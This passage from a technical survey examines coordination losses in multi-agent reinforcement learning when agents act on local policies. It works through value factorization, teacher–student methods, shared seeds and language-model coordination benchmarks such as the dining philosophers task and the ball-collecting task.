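Suppose both agents try all three actions equally often. An agent then earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or −5.33, from A and −4 from either B or C. The best additive fit is the sum of the two agents' averages minus the overall average of −4.44. This fit ranks A last, so the agents choose B or C and earn 0 instead of 8.

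If the partner chooses A with probability *p*, A averages $20p - 12$ and the other actions average $-12p$, so A looks better only when *p* is above 3/8. An agent that tries A is penalized when its partner explores other actions.

Monotonic mixing is more flexible, but an agent's ranking of its own actions must still be the same whatever its partner does. In this game the ranking has to change, because A is best if the partner chooses A and worst otherwise. The fit must therefore get some joint actions wrong, and the table shows two ways to do so:

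| Joint action | True reward | Additive fit | Monotonic fit, A ranked last | Monotonic fit, A ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | −8 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | −6 |

With equal exploration, the fit that ranks A first is slightly more accurate, with a total squared error of 288 against 320. Gradient training can still end at the fit that ranks A last, because it learns simple averages early and those favour B and C. That fit also becomes the more accurate one once each agent chooses A less than about 32% of the time. In Son and colleagues' tests, both VDN and QMIX missed the best joint action.

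Neither agent needs anything from the other during execution to play the best joint action here. "Always choose A" is a deterministic local policy, and when both agents follow it, the resulting product policy is worth 8. The whole loss therefore comes from learning. The IGM condition does not cause this loss, since utilities that rank A first for both agents satisfy the condition. Later methods such as QPLEX keep it but allow more flexible mixing.

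In the channel example, by contrast, no utilities can satisfy IGM for a value based on both queues. When both transmitters have packets, one must wait, but that same transmitter must send when the other's queue is empty. It can't tell these cases apart, so more flexible mixing would not help.

### Policies that choose one action after another

A central controller for many agents faces a huge number of joint actions. It can avoid listing them by choosing for one agent at a time:

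$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid \mathbf{h}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Every joint policy can be written as a product of factors, one per agent, each conditioned on the actions of the agents before it. This form is called autoregressive. Two leading centralized methods, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) and Sable, generate actions this way, much as a language model generates words. Separate agents cannot execute such a policy because they lack the earlier agents' actions. *ACPO* points out that MAT also needs an encoding of all the agents' observations.

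*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example in which students lose their teacher's coordination because they can't see each other's actions. Three agents each name an integer, and the team succeeds if the sum is 10. An autoregressive teacher has agent 1 pick 3 or 4 at random, agent 2 always say 3, and agent 3 say whatever brings the sum to 10, so it always succeeds. Agent 3's student sees only the target, not agent 1's choice, so it learns to say 3 or 4 with equal probability. The sum is then 9, 10 or 11, and the team succeeds half the time.

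The agents have no private information in this task, and they could always succeed by saying 4, 3 and 3. The loss occurs because the teacher chooses a random plan over a fixed one that is just as good. A reward that measures only the teacher's success does not favor the fixed plan.

### Joint policies with a local part

The remedies below are all meant to produce better product policies, so they can reduce only the learning loss. One variant of the most recent method also relaxes the execution limit by giving the agents a shared seed.

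An early approach, the conditional policy factorization of Wang and colleagues, trains a joint policy and local policies together. A local network scores each agent's actions from that agent's own information, and a correction network adjusts the scores using the actions that earlier agents have just chosen. The corrected policies collect the training data, and both the corrected and local policies learn from the same batches. The agents discard the correction at deployment.

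In the paper's motivating example, two agents steer a point towards any of four equally good goals. The point moves only if both choose the same direction. An older method that treated the agents as independent throughout training learned nothing useful, while the corrected policies reached all four goals. A team without the correction can do just as well by always heading for the same goal.

The paper proves that exact updates bring the corrected policies to the best joint policy for an objective that also rewards randomness, assuming finitely many actions and agents that all see the state. The equal-value theorem discussed earlier shows that some product policy is worth just as much under full observability. Neither result proves that the trained local networks will find that product policy.

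AgentMixer ties the joint policy more tightly to the local ones. A network called the policy modifier takes the full state and every agent's local policy and produces a correlated joint policy for training. A constraint keeps the most likely joint action equal to the combination of the agents' most likely local actions. With continuous actions, for example, the local policies set the mean of the joint distribution and the modifier sets only its spread. The agents can coordinate how they explore, but the modifier can't make their most likely joint action depend on information hidden from them.

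By the convergence theorem, the resulting product policy is an approximate correlated equilibrium. Because the deployed agents receive no correlated signals, this guarantees only that no agent can gain much by changing its own policy alone. Always choosing B in the three-by-three game also meets that standard.

On SMACv2, the randomized StarCraft battles described earlier, AgentMixer won 66% to 71% of battles on the three maps with five units per side. The best competing method on each map won 51% to 63%. With ten units per side, AgentMixer led on one map, tied on one and trailed on one.

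### Keeping the teacher close to its students

Multi-agent guided policy optimization (MAGPO) uses an autoregressive teacher, called the guider, but repeatedly pulls it back to something the students can execute. In its theoretical form, each round has four steps:

1. The guider acts in the environment and collects data. At this point it behaves exactly like the current local policies, $\pi_k$.
2. The guider improves by raising the probability of joint actions with high expected reward *Q*. With step size η and a constant *z(s)* that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the new guider is

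$$\hat{\mu}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s, \mathbf{a})}}{z(s)}$$

3. The students move to the product policy closest to the new guider. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\hat{\mu})$ over the students' own actions.
4. The guider returns to the students' new policy, and the next round begins.

The divergence in step 3 becomes infinite if the students ever take a joint action that the guider never takes. For the random teacher in the sum-to-10 task, the closest product policies are therefore "always 4, 3, 3" and "always 3, 3, 4". Minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction would give the averaged students, which fail half the time.

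Li, Xie and Lu prove that no round lowers the students' expected reward. The old local policies are always available in step 3, so the new ones must be at least as close to the improved guider as the old ones are. Rearranging that inequality shows that the new policies choose actions with at least as high an average *Q*. The proof assumes that every agent sees the state and that training stores a separate, exact policy for each state. It also doesn't guarantee that the team reaches the best policy. In the three-by-three game, a team that always chooses B will keep choosing B, because the formula in step 2 can't raise an action's probability from zero.

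The practical version uses neural networks and local observations, which the proof does not cover. It keeps the ratio between the guider's and the student's action probabilities between 1/δ and δ instead of resetting the guider. A small δ worked better on a sum-to-target task, where the guider tended to learn plans that the students couldn't copy. A larger δ worked better on a warehouse task, where the guider was easy to copy. Designers therefore have to tune δ for each task.

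The tests covered 43 tasks. Direct imitation used the same kind of autoregressive teacher without the ratio limit. MAPPO, a standard method, trains local policies with a centralized critic and no teacher. CoordSum, a harder version of the sum-to-10 task, sets a new target at each of 100 steps. A correct sum gives a reward of 2, or 1 if an opponent guesses the first agent's number from its past choices.

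| Task | Direct imitation | MAPPO | MAGPO | Sable, with central execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoordSum, 3 agents, 10 actions | 112.0 | 156.4 | 153.1 | 153.7 |
| CoordSum, 5 agents, 20 actions | 19.6 | 142.5 | 157.6 | 48.4 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 14.4 | 26.3 | 31.0 | 43.6 |
| Large warehouse, 4 robots | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

The loss from imitation is clearest in the three-agent CoordSum task, where a centralized policy of the same kind scored 153.7 and the imitating students scored 112.0. But MAPPO, which had no teacher, scored highest on that task. With five agents, the teacher, Sable, also did badly, which probably explains some of the students' low score. CoordSum also gives every agent the step number, which the team could use as a shared clock to vary its plan and surprise the opponent.

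MAGPO had the best score among the decentralized methods on 32 of the 43 tasks, including all 15 warehouse tasks. On 20 tasks, it also beat the centralized methods. In the tiny warehouse, it closed part of the gap to Sable, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap any set of local policies could close.

In *CtoD-MAT*, a two-page abstract from 2026, Takayama and Fujita gradually move agents from coordinated to local control during training. At first, all agents choose actions in sequence and share information. A schedule then moves more and more of them to local control, until none sees another agent's action or observation. A second network, the mediator, picks which agents remain in the coordinated group. The first agent in a sequence has no earlier actions to react to, much like an agent that acts alone, so one shared network can handle both.

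On four maps from the original StarCraft benchmark, the final local policies matched or beat MAPPO and HAPPO, a method that updates one agent at a time:

| Map | CtoD-MAT | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 96.8% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| MMM2 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 98.4% | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 88.3% | 78.1% | 65.6% |

The method has no theoretical guarantee, and Takayama and Fujita did not run tests to separate the schedule's effect from the mediator's, which they leave to later work. The original benchmark is also a weak test of how agents use private information, since teams can win many of its maps with a memorized sequence of moves.

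### Local values without factorization

Decentralized Asymmetric DQN (Dec-ADQN) removes the constraints that cause the error in value factorization. During training, a central network *U* estimates the value of each joint action from the state and all the agents' histories. Each agent separately learns to predict the same target from its own history and action. With exact training, the agent's value is

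$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big]$$

Averaging is useful here because an agent needs the average reward of each option to compare its options under uncertainty. The same averaging ruins an imitated action, since the average of two good actions may be a bad one.

Bhati and colleagues prove that a version of the method reaches a person-by-person optimal policy, in which no agent can improve the team's reward by changing only its own policy. Unlike the theorems for conditional factorization and MAGPO, this one allows local observations. It assumes a finite task with a fixed horizon, exact estimates, and updates to one agent at a time. The practical algorithm trains all the networks at once, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

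The three-by-three game shows that person-by-person optimality can be a weak guarantee. When the agents explore all actions equally, each agent's average reward is −5.33 for A and −4 for B or C, so each ranks A last, as VDN does. If both agents already choose B, either one switching to A alone lowers the reward from 0 to −12. Dropping the factorization makes the central value accurate, but each agent still evaluates its actions against its partner's current behaviour.

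Dec-ADQN matched or beat four value-based methods, including VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, on all five layouts of a cooking game in which agents see only their surroundings. The gains were largest on layouts that require close coordination. On one of these, agents learned to pass ingredients across a counter in some runs and walked around it in others. On SMACv2-style maps with random units and starting positions, Dec-ADQN did worse than value factorization. Bhati and colleagues suspect that each agent has to average over too many possible situations on these maps. They did not compare Dec-ADQN with policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO.

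Agent-chained policy optimization (ACPO) addresses the partner problem. It treats a simultaneous choice as a sequence, as autoregressive methods do, but each agent receives the earlier agents' action probabilities instead of the actions they have drawn. Each agent can compute these probabilities itself if it sees the state and has a copy of the others' policies. The agents then draw their actions independently, so their joint policy is still a product policy.

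In the three-by-three game, suppose both agents start by always choosing B:

1. Agent 2 works out its best reply to each fixed policy that agent 1 might adopt. It would answer A with A, and B or C with B or C.
2. Agent 1 evaluates its own options using those replies. A leads to 8, and B and C lead to 0, so it switches to A.
3. Agent 2 computes agent 1's new policy and chooses A as well.

Neither agent could have improved the reward alone, but agent 1 can now take agent 2's reply into account. In a similar game in the paper, the rewards for matching on A, B and C are 5, 10 and 20, and any mismatch gives −20. When both agents start by choosing A 60% of the time, training them independently or in turn leaves the team with a reward of 5, while ACPO reaches 20.

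The paper proves that if every agent sees the state, the version that stores exact values in a table reaches the best joint policy from any starting point. This removes the learning loss in such tasks. With local observations, an agent can't compute the others' probabilities, so it trains a network to predict them from its own history, and the proof no longer applies. The amount of computation also grows with team size, since the last of *n* agents must first evaluate the policies of the *n* − 1 agents before it.

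ACPO beat MAPPO and HAPPO on every warehouse task tested, and its lead grew with the number of robots. Across five SMACv2 maps, its average reward was higher than QMIX's on three and lower on two. When the researchers kept the predicted probabilities as inputs but removed the chained evaluation, performance fell to about MAPPO's level. The gain therefore came from evaluating each agent's choice through the replies of the agents after it, rather than from the extra input.

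### Separating teacher errors from the product gap

Lee and colleagues train agents on a fixed set of recorded joint actions, so the agents cannot try new actions during training. Their teacher is a flow model, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps until it becomes a joint action. Ordinary training pairs each noise value with a randomly chosen recording. If the recordings contain two different plans, training pulls nearby noise values towards both, and the teacher sometimes produces a joint action between the two.

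Their method, mode-support semi-discrete optimal transport (MoSDOT), decides in advance which noise leads to which plan:

1. It groups the recorded joint actions into a finite list of plans, or modes, and gives each a weight $b_k$ equal to its share of the recordings.
2. It divides the space of noise values into regions, one per mode. A noise value **z** goes to the mode *k* with the smallest $c(\mathbf{z}, k) - g_k$, where *c* is the squared distance between them. The method adjusts the numbers $g_k$ until each region has probability $b_k$.
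3. It trains the teacher to move the noise in each region to that region's mode.
4. It trains one student per agent to copy the teacher, using only the agent's own observation and its own part of the noise. A value estimate also steers the students towards higher rewards.

If the regions are exact and the teacher is trained exactly, it produces only the listed modes, at the right frequencies. This guarantee does not cover the students.

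In one test, each of three agents could head for either of two landmarks. All eight combinations were valid, so the agents could succeed by choosing independently, and any loss came from training. The table gives the share of agents' actions that pointed at a valid landmark, and how strongly the teacher's action for one agent depended on the other agents' noise relative to that agent's own. IMLE and drifting are two other ways to train a teacher that produces several distinct plans.

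| Teacher | Dependence on others' noise | Valid actions, teacher | Valid actions, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow | 0.07 | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| IMLE | 0.29 | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Drifting | 0.77 | 95.2% | 36.4% |
| MoSDOT | 0.05 | 98.3% | 97.1% |

A teacher's accuracy poorly predicts its students' accuracy. The drifting teacher was usually right, but it chose each agent's landmark largely from noise the agent could not see, so its students averaged the two directions.

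On standard benchmarks, MoSDOT helped most when the recordings contained varied behaviour. It averaged 82.6 on a task where agents spread out over landmarks, against 65.8 for MAC-Flow, the method it builds on. On the original StarCraft maps, MoSDOT averaged 16.7 and MAC-Flow 15.6, but on SMACv2 MoSDOT scored lower, with 11.9 against 13.1. The largest SMACv2 dataset had 88,729 modes for 200,000 recordings, so grouping the recordings into modes simplified it very little.

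Lee and colleagues separate the teacher's errors from the limits of independent action using the shared-seeds example, an even mix of the opposite actions (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). A valid pair receives a reward of 1. Students that match each agent's action frequencies under a perfect teacher, but choose independently, get an expected reward of 1/2. If the teacher produces the invalid pair (0, 0) with probability *m*, their expected reward is $(1-m)^2/2$. At *m* = 0.2 that is 0.32, so the teacher's errors reduce the reward by 0.18 and independent choice reduces it by the other 0.5.

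The paper calls this 0.5 the strict-product gap and treats it as a basic limit of independent execution. The gap arises only when the agents must reproduce the mixture of both plans. They can still earn the full reward of 1 by fixing one valid pair in advance.

Even the figure of 1/2 is too optimistic for exact squared-error imitation. In this example, MoSDOT assigns a plan based on which agent's noise value is larger. Each student sees only its own value, so it again learns an average, somewhere between −1 and +1.

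The shared-randomness variant gives all agents a common noise component in addition to their private ones, so the result is a shared-seed policy. The agents use the common component to pick the same plan, and in the two-plan example the students then produce only valid pairs. With *K* equally likely plans, about $\log_2 K$ shared bits per choice are enough. The variant relaxes the execution limit, but the paper demonstrates it only on this example, not on the benchmarks.

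The paper also states that the variant can reproduce any mixture of product policies, including mixtures whose weights depend on all the agents' observations. This claim holds only if every agent has all those observations. When observations are private, an agent cannot use a seed that is independent of them to work out which plan suits what its teammates have seen.

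## Identical AI agents acting at once without messages

When each agent can have its own policy, designers can often prevent clashes by fixing a plan in advance, such as "agent 1 takes the first job and agent 2 takes the second". They cannot do this if every agent runs the same policy on the same input. Teams of language-model agents are often close to this situation because they are several instances of one model with nearly the same prompt.

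### What identical agents can and cannot do

Identical agents can act differently if each makes its own random choice, but they cannot reliably take different roles. This makes dividing work harder than making the same choice. Being identical is harmless when the agents have to match, because they agree every time if they all pick the first item on a list.

Suppose *N* copies choose at the same moment among *K* targets, and each must end up with a different one. Every copy picks target *k* with probability $p_k$. The probability that all the choices differ is

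$$P = N! \sum_{k_1 < \dots < k_N} p_{k_1} p_{k_2} \cdots p_{k_N}$$

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that *P* is largest when all targets are equally likely. To see why, take any two targets and shift probability between them while keeping their total fixed. Only the terms that contain both targets change, and these are proportional to the product of the two probabilities, which is largest when they are equal. With equal probabilities, the second agent avoids the first agent's target with probability $1 - 1/K$, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability $1 - 2/K$, and so on:

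$$P_{\max} = \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right)$$

Two agents with eight targets succeed at most 7/8 of the time. For five agents and five targets, the limit is 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5 = 0.0384, so they fail more than 96% of the time. Five agents with different policies could succeed every time.

A shared seed does not raise the limit, because copies that read the same value still choose with equal probabilities.

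If the agents can try again, the limit matters much less. Two copies that each choose uniformly at random among eight targets collide three times in a row with probability 1/512. Once they choose differently, their histories differ, and a shared rule can use that difference to assign roles, for example "whoever took the target higher on the list goes first from now on".

### Choosing exactly two agents out of five

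Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, use a similar calculation to argue that independent policies are too limited. Exactly two of five drones must climb to a higher altitude to relay messages. If each climbs with probability *p*, the team succeeds with probability

$$\binom{5}{2}p^2(1-p)^3$$

The probability of success is highest at *p* = 2/5, where it equals 0.3456. A central controller always succeeds, and the paper attributes the whole gap to the agents' joint policy being a product of independent policies.

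But the calculation also assumes that all five drones use the same *p*. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the other three never do, which is also a product policy, exactly two climb every time. The 34.56% limit therefore comes from requiring the drones to be identical, not from having them act independently.

The paper's main experiment adds private information by showing each of six agents its own random number between 0 and 1, which might represent its battery level. The team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the others don't. If the same two agents always act, the team succeeds 1 time in 15 on average. If every agent instead acts when its number is above 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time. Identical policies now do better than fixed roles, but they still often fail because no agent knows the others' numbers.

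An action-graph policy has a node for each combination of an agent and one of its possible actions. At every step:

1. A shared network encodes each agent's observation together with each action it could take.
2. An attention network passes information among all the nodes.
3. Each agent combines the results for its own nodes into a summary, which the paper calls a coordination context.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, given its own history and this context.

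The method succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 23.2% to 45.0% for the other methods. When the researchers cut the links between different agents' nodes, its performance fell to about the level of the others. The method also had the highest final return on six simulated tasks with moving agents.

These contexts need the other agents' observations at execution as well as in training. The published algorithm takes the full list of local observations as input at each step. An agent that receives information about all six numbers can check whether its own is among the top two, so the 95.7% result is for pooled observations. Gupta and colleagues describe the method as a limited relaxation of independent execution. In the method that scored 45.0%, agents also pass messages when they act. This is probably a better explanation for why it exceeded 32.9% than those suggested in the paper, such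 as chance and training effects.

The contexts give the agents information but no shared randomness, so for any given set of observations they still choose independently. Five drones with identical observations would all compute the same context, and if they also shared the network that scores actions, they could do no better than 34.56%.

### Language models as dining philosophers

The language models in the following experiments had no training on the tasks, jointly or separately. Each model reads a description of the rules and then acts. The results therefore show how existing models behave when they first act together, and jointly trained models might do much better.

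*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks or wait. A philosopher with two forks eats and then puts them back. If all five grab their left forks at once, nobody can eat. An episode counts as a deadlock if at any point every fork is held and nobody has two, or if the group has not eaten enough after 30 steps.

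Each philosopher is a separate instance of one model and sees only its own situation and the two forks beside it. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They are wide because each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes.

| Model | Deadlock, all act at once | Deadlock, one acts at a time | Meals per step, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.446 |
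| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.146 |
| Random actions | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.303 |

Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

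Random players had the fewest deadlocks because randomness breaks the symmetry. However, the groups run by GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate almost 50% more meals, so a low deadlock rate does not mean a high reward. Taking turns also breaks the symmetry, since each philosopher sees what the previous ones did. Claude still failed often in that mode because it waited too much and ran out of time. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions in deadlocked episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini.

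Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all philosophers acting at once:

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) |
| Prompt leaves out the goal | 100% (83.9–100) |
| Prompt asks for a prediction of the neighbours' actions | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Prompt advises sometimes waiting before grabbing | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Prompt tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% (0–16.1) |
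| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) |

The odd-and-even rule gives the philosophers roles, and they ate 0.733 meals per step in each of the 20 episodes. The advice to sometimes wait adds only randomness. It prevented deadlock just as well, but the group ate only 0.275 meals per step. The prediction prompt also told philosophers to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab, so its success may not come from prediction.

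One round of messages probably fails because all the philosophers write at the same time. If each announces that it will take its left fork, they learn that their plans clash but not who should give way. Further rounds let them revise those plans.

The result for ten philosophers shows that the instances did not behave as exact copies. Exact copies would all grab the fork on the same side and deadlock at a table of any size. When their choices vary a little, a larger table offers more chances for somebody to get two forks.

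Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether a group coordinates. But they tested most of the protocol changes on only one model, and under the default protocol, rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models.

### Matching and differing in matrix games

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models played single-round games with two to ten actions. Each instance was told that its counterpart was the same model, saw the payoff table and gave a probability for every action. Some games rewarded choosing the same action, and others rewarded choosing different ones. The instances were told to maximize their own payoffs, so these were not strictly team tasks.

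The score for a game is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the players' joint payoff, *O* is the best possible joint payoff and *W* is the worst. *N* is the joint payoff of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (one in which both players use the same policy). A positive score counts as beating the Nash equilibrium.

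The benchmark is low in matching games. Suppose both players get 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The symmetric equilibria are "both choose A", "both choose B", and a mixed one in which each player chooses A with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average. The benchmark uses the mixed one. Two copies that always choose A therefore score (1 − 2/3)/(2 − 2/3) = 0.25, although this equilibrium gives each player only half as much as both choosing B.

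In a game that rewards choosing different actions, the same baseline can be the highest payoff that identical policies can reach. Suppose there are two actions and both players get 1 if they choose differently. If each independently picks A with probability *p*, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. The baseline, the symmetric equilibrium, already gives 1/2, so identical policies cannot score above 0.

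Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, including the one that rewards agents for acting differently. Most of the eleven smaller models made only partial gains. Several, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, had positive scores when the agents had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. Larger models were not consistently better.

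GPT-5.6 Luna's score in the differing games is far above what identical policies should allow, so something must have distinguished the two instances. The experiment addressed them as Player 1 and Player 2, and the model probably used these labels as roles. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the agents had no player index to break the tie, but this is hard to reconcile with the set-up and the scores.

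The smaller models also played team games with four to six agents. In the matching game, two models tied for the best score, 0.13, when agents had two actions to choose from, but both scored below 0 with three actions. Nearly all scores in the other team games were also below 0 with three actions. The two strongest models did not play these games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether their success extends to larger groups.

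### Dividing work by role

Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a task in which agents must sometimes choose the same action and sometimes different ones. In one version, two robots have ten steps to collect eight balls from a table. A light ball needs exactly one robot, and if both reach for it, neither gets it. A heavy ball needs both robots at once. The robots act simultaneously without messages, and an episode succeeds only if they collect every ball. Both run the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with prompts that differ only in a line naming one the Leader and the other the Follower.

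The method, Theory of Scene, adds three instructions to the prompt. The agent first decides whether the roles and the scene already assign the work to particular agents. It then decides whether each target needs everyone, a single agent or several stages in order. Finally, it divides the work among the whole team and does its own part. For example, both agents can put the light balls in the same order, with the Leader taking the first and the Follower the second.

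The researchers compared this with a plain prompt and with a Theory of Mind prompt, which asks the agent to predict its partner's choice and respond to it. Each setting had 150 episodes:

| Prompt | Light balls | Heavy balls | Four of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Theory of Mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

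Theory of Scene outscored Theory of Mind by 26.7 points for light balls (95% interval 19.3–34.0), 13.3 for heavy balls (8.7–18.0) and 45.3 for the mixture (37.3–53.3). Three other models averaged between 98.0% and 100% with the same method.

Under the Theory of Mind prompt, the robots predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90% of the time with heavy balls, but only about 30% of the time with light ones, where they needed prediction most. A robot that expects its partner to take the red ball may switch to the blue one, but a partner that reasons the same way switches too.

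To measure how much the role line matters, the researchers kept the Theory of Scene instructions and changed only the labels. The table shows success with light balls. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 the model always takes its most likely next word.

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% |

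With heavy balls, success was 100% regardless of the labels. Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot replace a distinction between the agents. That was true of their models, but the task itself does not require a distinction. They calculate that identical agents can collect eight light balls in four steps with a probability of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27. This assumes the agents keep identical probabilities after every success, but each agent can see which balls it and its partner have taken, so their histories differ once they have taken different balls.

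Two identical robots could therefore choose evenly at random until they first pick different balls, then use that difference to assign roles. They would finish in four steps with probability 7/8. They would miss the ten-step limit only if they collided seven times in a row, which would happen about once in two million episodes. The 12.7% success rate with identical labels comes from how the model chooses, not from a limit set by symmetry. Distinct labels make the task much easier because the model does not have to find such a plan or randomize evenly.

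Differences in what the agents see can also break the symmetry, but they make it harder for the agents to match their choices. When one robot saw the list of balls in reverse order, success with the plain prompt rose to 94.7% for light balls and fell to 0% for heavy ones. Each robot tended to reach for the ball at the top of its own list. Theory of Scene still reached 99.3% for light balls and 93.3% for heavy ones, often because both robots sorted the balls by name.

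The method also helped on two established benchmarks without messages. Five agents harvesting a shared resource collected 400 units on average, compared to 207 with Theory of Mind. In a cooking task, two agents made 1.67 times as many dishes as with the plain prompt, compared to 1.41 times with Theory of Mind.

### Obvious choices and partners known to be copies

People who cannot communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. Asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, for example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that about 50 people had answered in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If $m_j$ of *n* participants choose option *j*, two participants drawn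 at random agree with probability

$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When told to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham questions. Some of the Nottingham questions depended on cultural associations, and when a prompt asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models did as well as people or better. Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families.

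More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. Copies can match this way when they see the same list, but not when the order differs, as it did for the robots with reversed lists.

A focal point does not help identical agents divide work, because the same option stands out to all of them. It can even make them worse at choosing the same option. When Yuan and colleagues used Aharon and colleagues' focal-point prompt in their own ball task, 42.0% of heavy-ball episodes succeeded, compared with 96.7% under the plain prompt.

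Knowing that a partner is a copy should help when the two have to interpret a signal the same way. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the team 10 for naming it correctly and loses 10 for a wrong guess. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs 5 and leaves a sure 5. She can also turn a light on or leave it off for free. If both read the light the same way, they earn 10. If they have no common code, Bob is as likely to be wrong as right, and they average 0. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

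Strangers should therefore remove the wall. Copies of the same model can signal with the light instead, if the model always links "on" with the same animal in both roles. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat and coordinated well with itself. Other models had no consistent habit, and they did worse when told that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about 50% of the time, down from more than 95%.

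Hayler and colleagues also included tasks in which the players have no natural roles. In one, two agents must swap ends of a tunnel whose narrow middle section fits only one. They make no progress if both try to enter at once or if both wait. The researchers compare this to a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine tasks.

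Newer models had mixed results in the cat-and-dog game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. None of these experiments tested the successors to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

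## What restores coordination: seeds, roles, conventions and messages

A remedy for one kind of coordination loss often does not help with another. Transmitter 2 cannot learn from a shared random seed whether transmitter 1 has a packet, and agents that only have to agree on one of two equally good plans do not need a message about the queues.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
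| Shared seed | The need to randomize together, because of an opponent, a limit on an average or a lack of memory | Private information, identical copies |
| Roles and conventions | Identical copies, clashes between equally good plans | Private information |
| Common-knowledge policies | Failure to use what all the agents have seen | Whatever only one agent has seen |
| Messages | Private information | The cost of sending, and lost messages |

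### Keeping a shared seed in step

Agents can replace a long stored list of coin tosses with one secret number *s* and a generator *G*, a program that turns *s* and an index *n* into a random-looking value *G(s, n)*. Agents with the same *s* and *n* compute the same value without communicating. In the shared-randomness variant of Lee and colleagues' method, every agent computes the common draw for each step this way and takes its private noise from a separate source. If both came from one running sequence, an extra private draw by one agent would shift all of that agent's later common draws.

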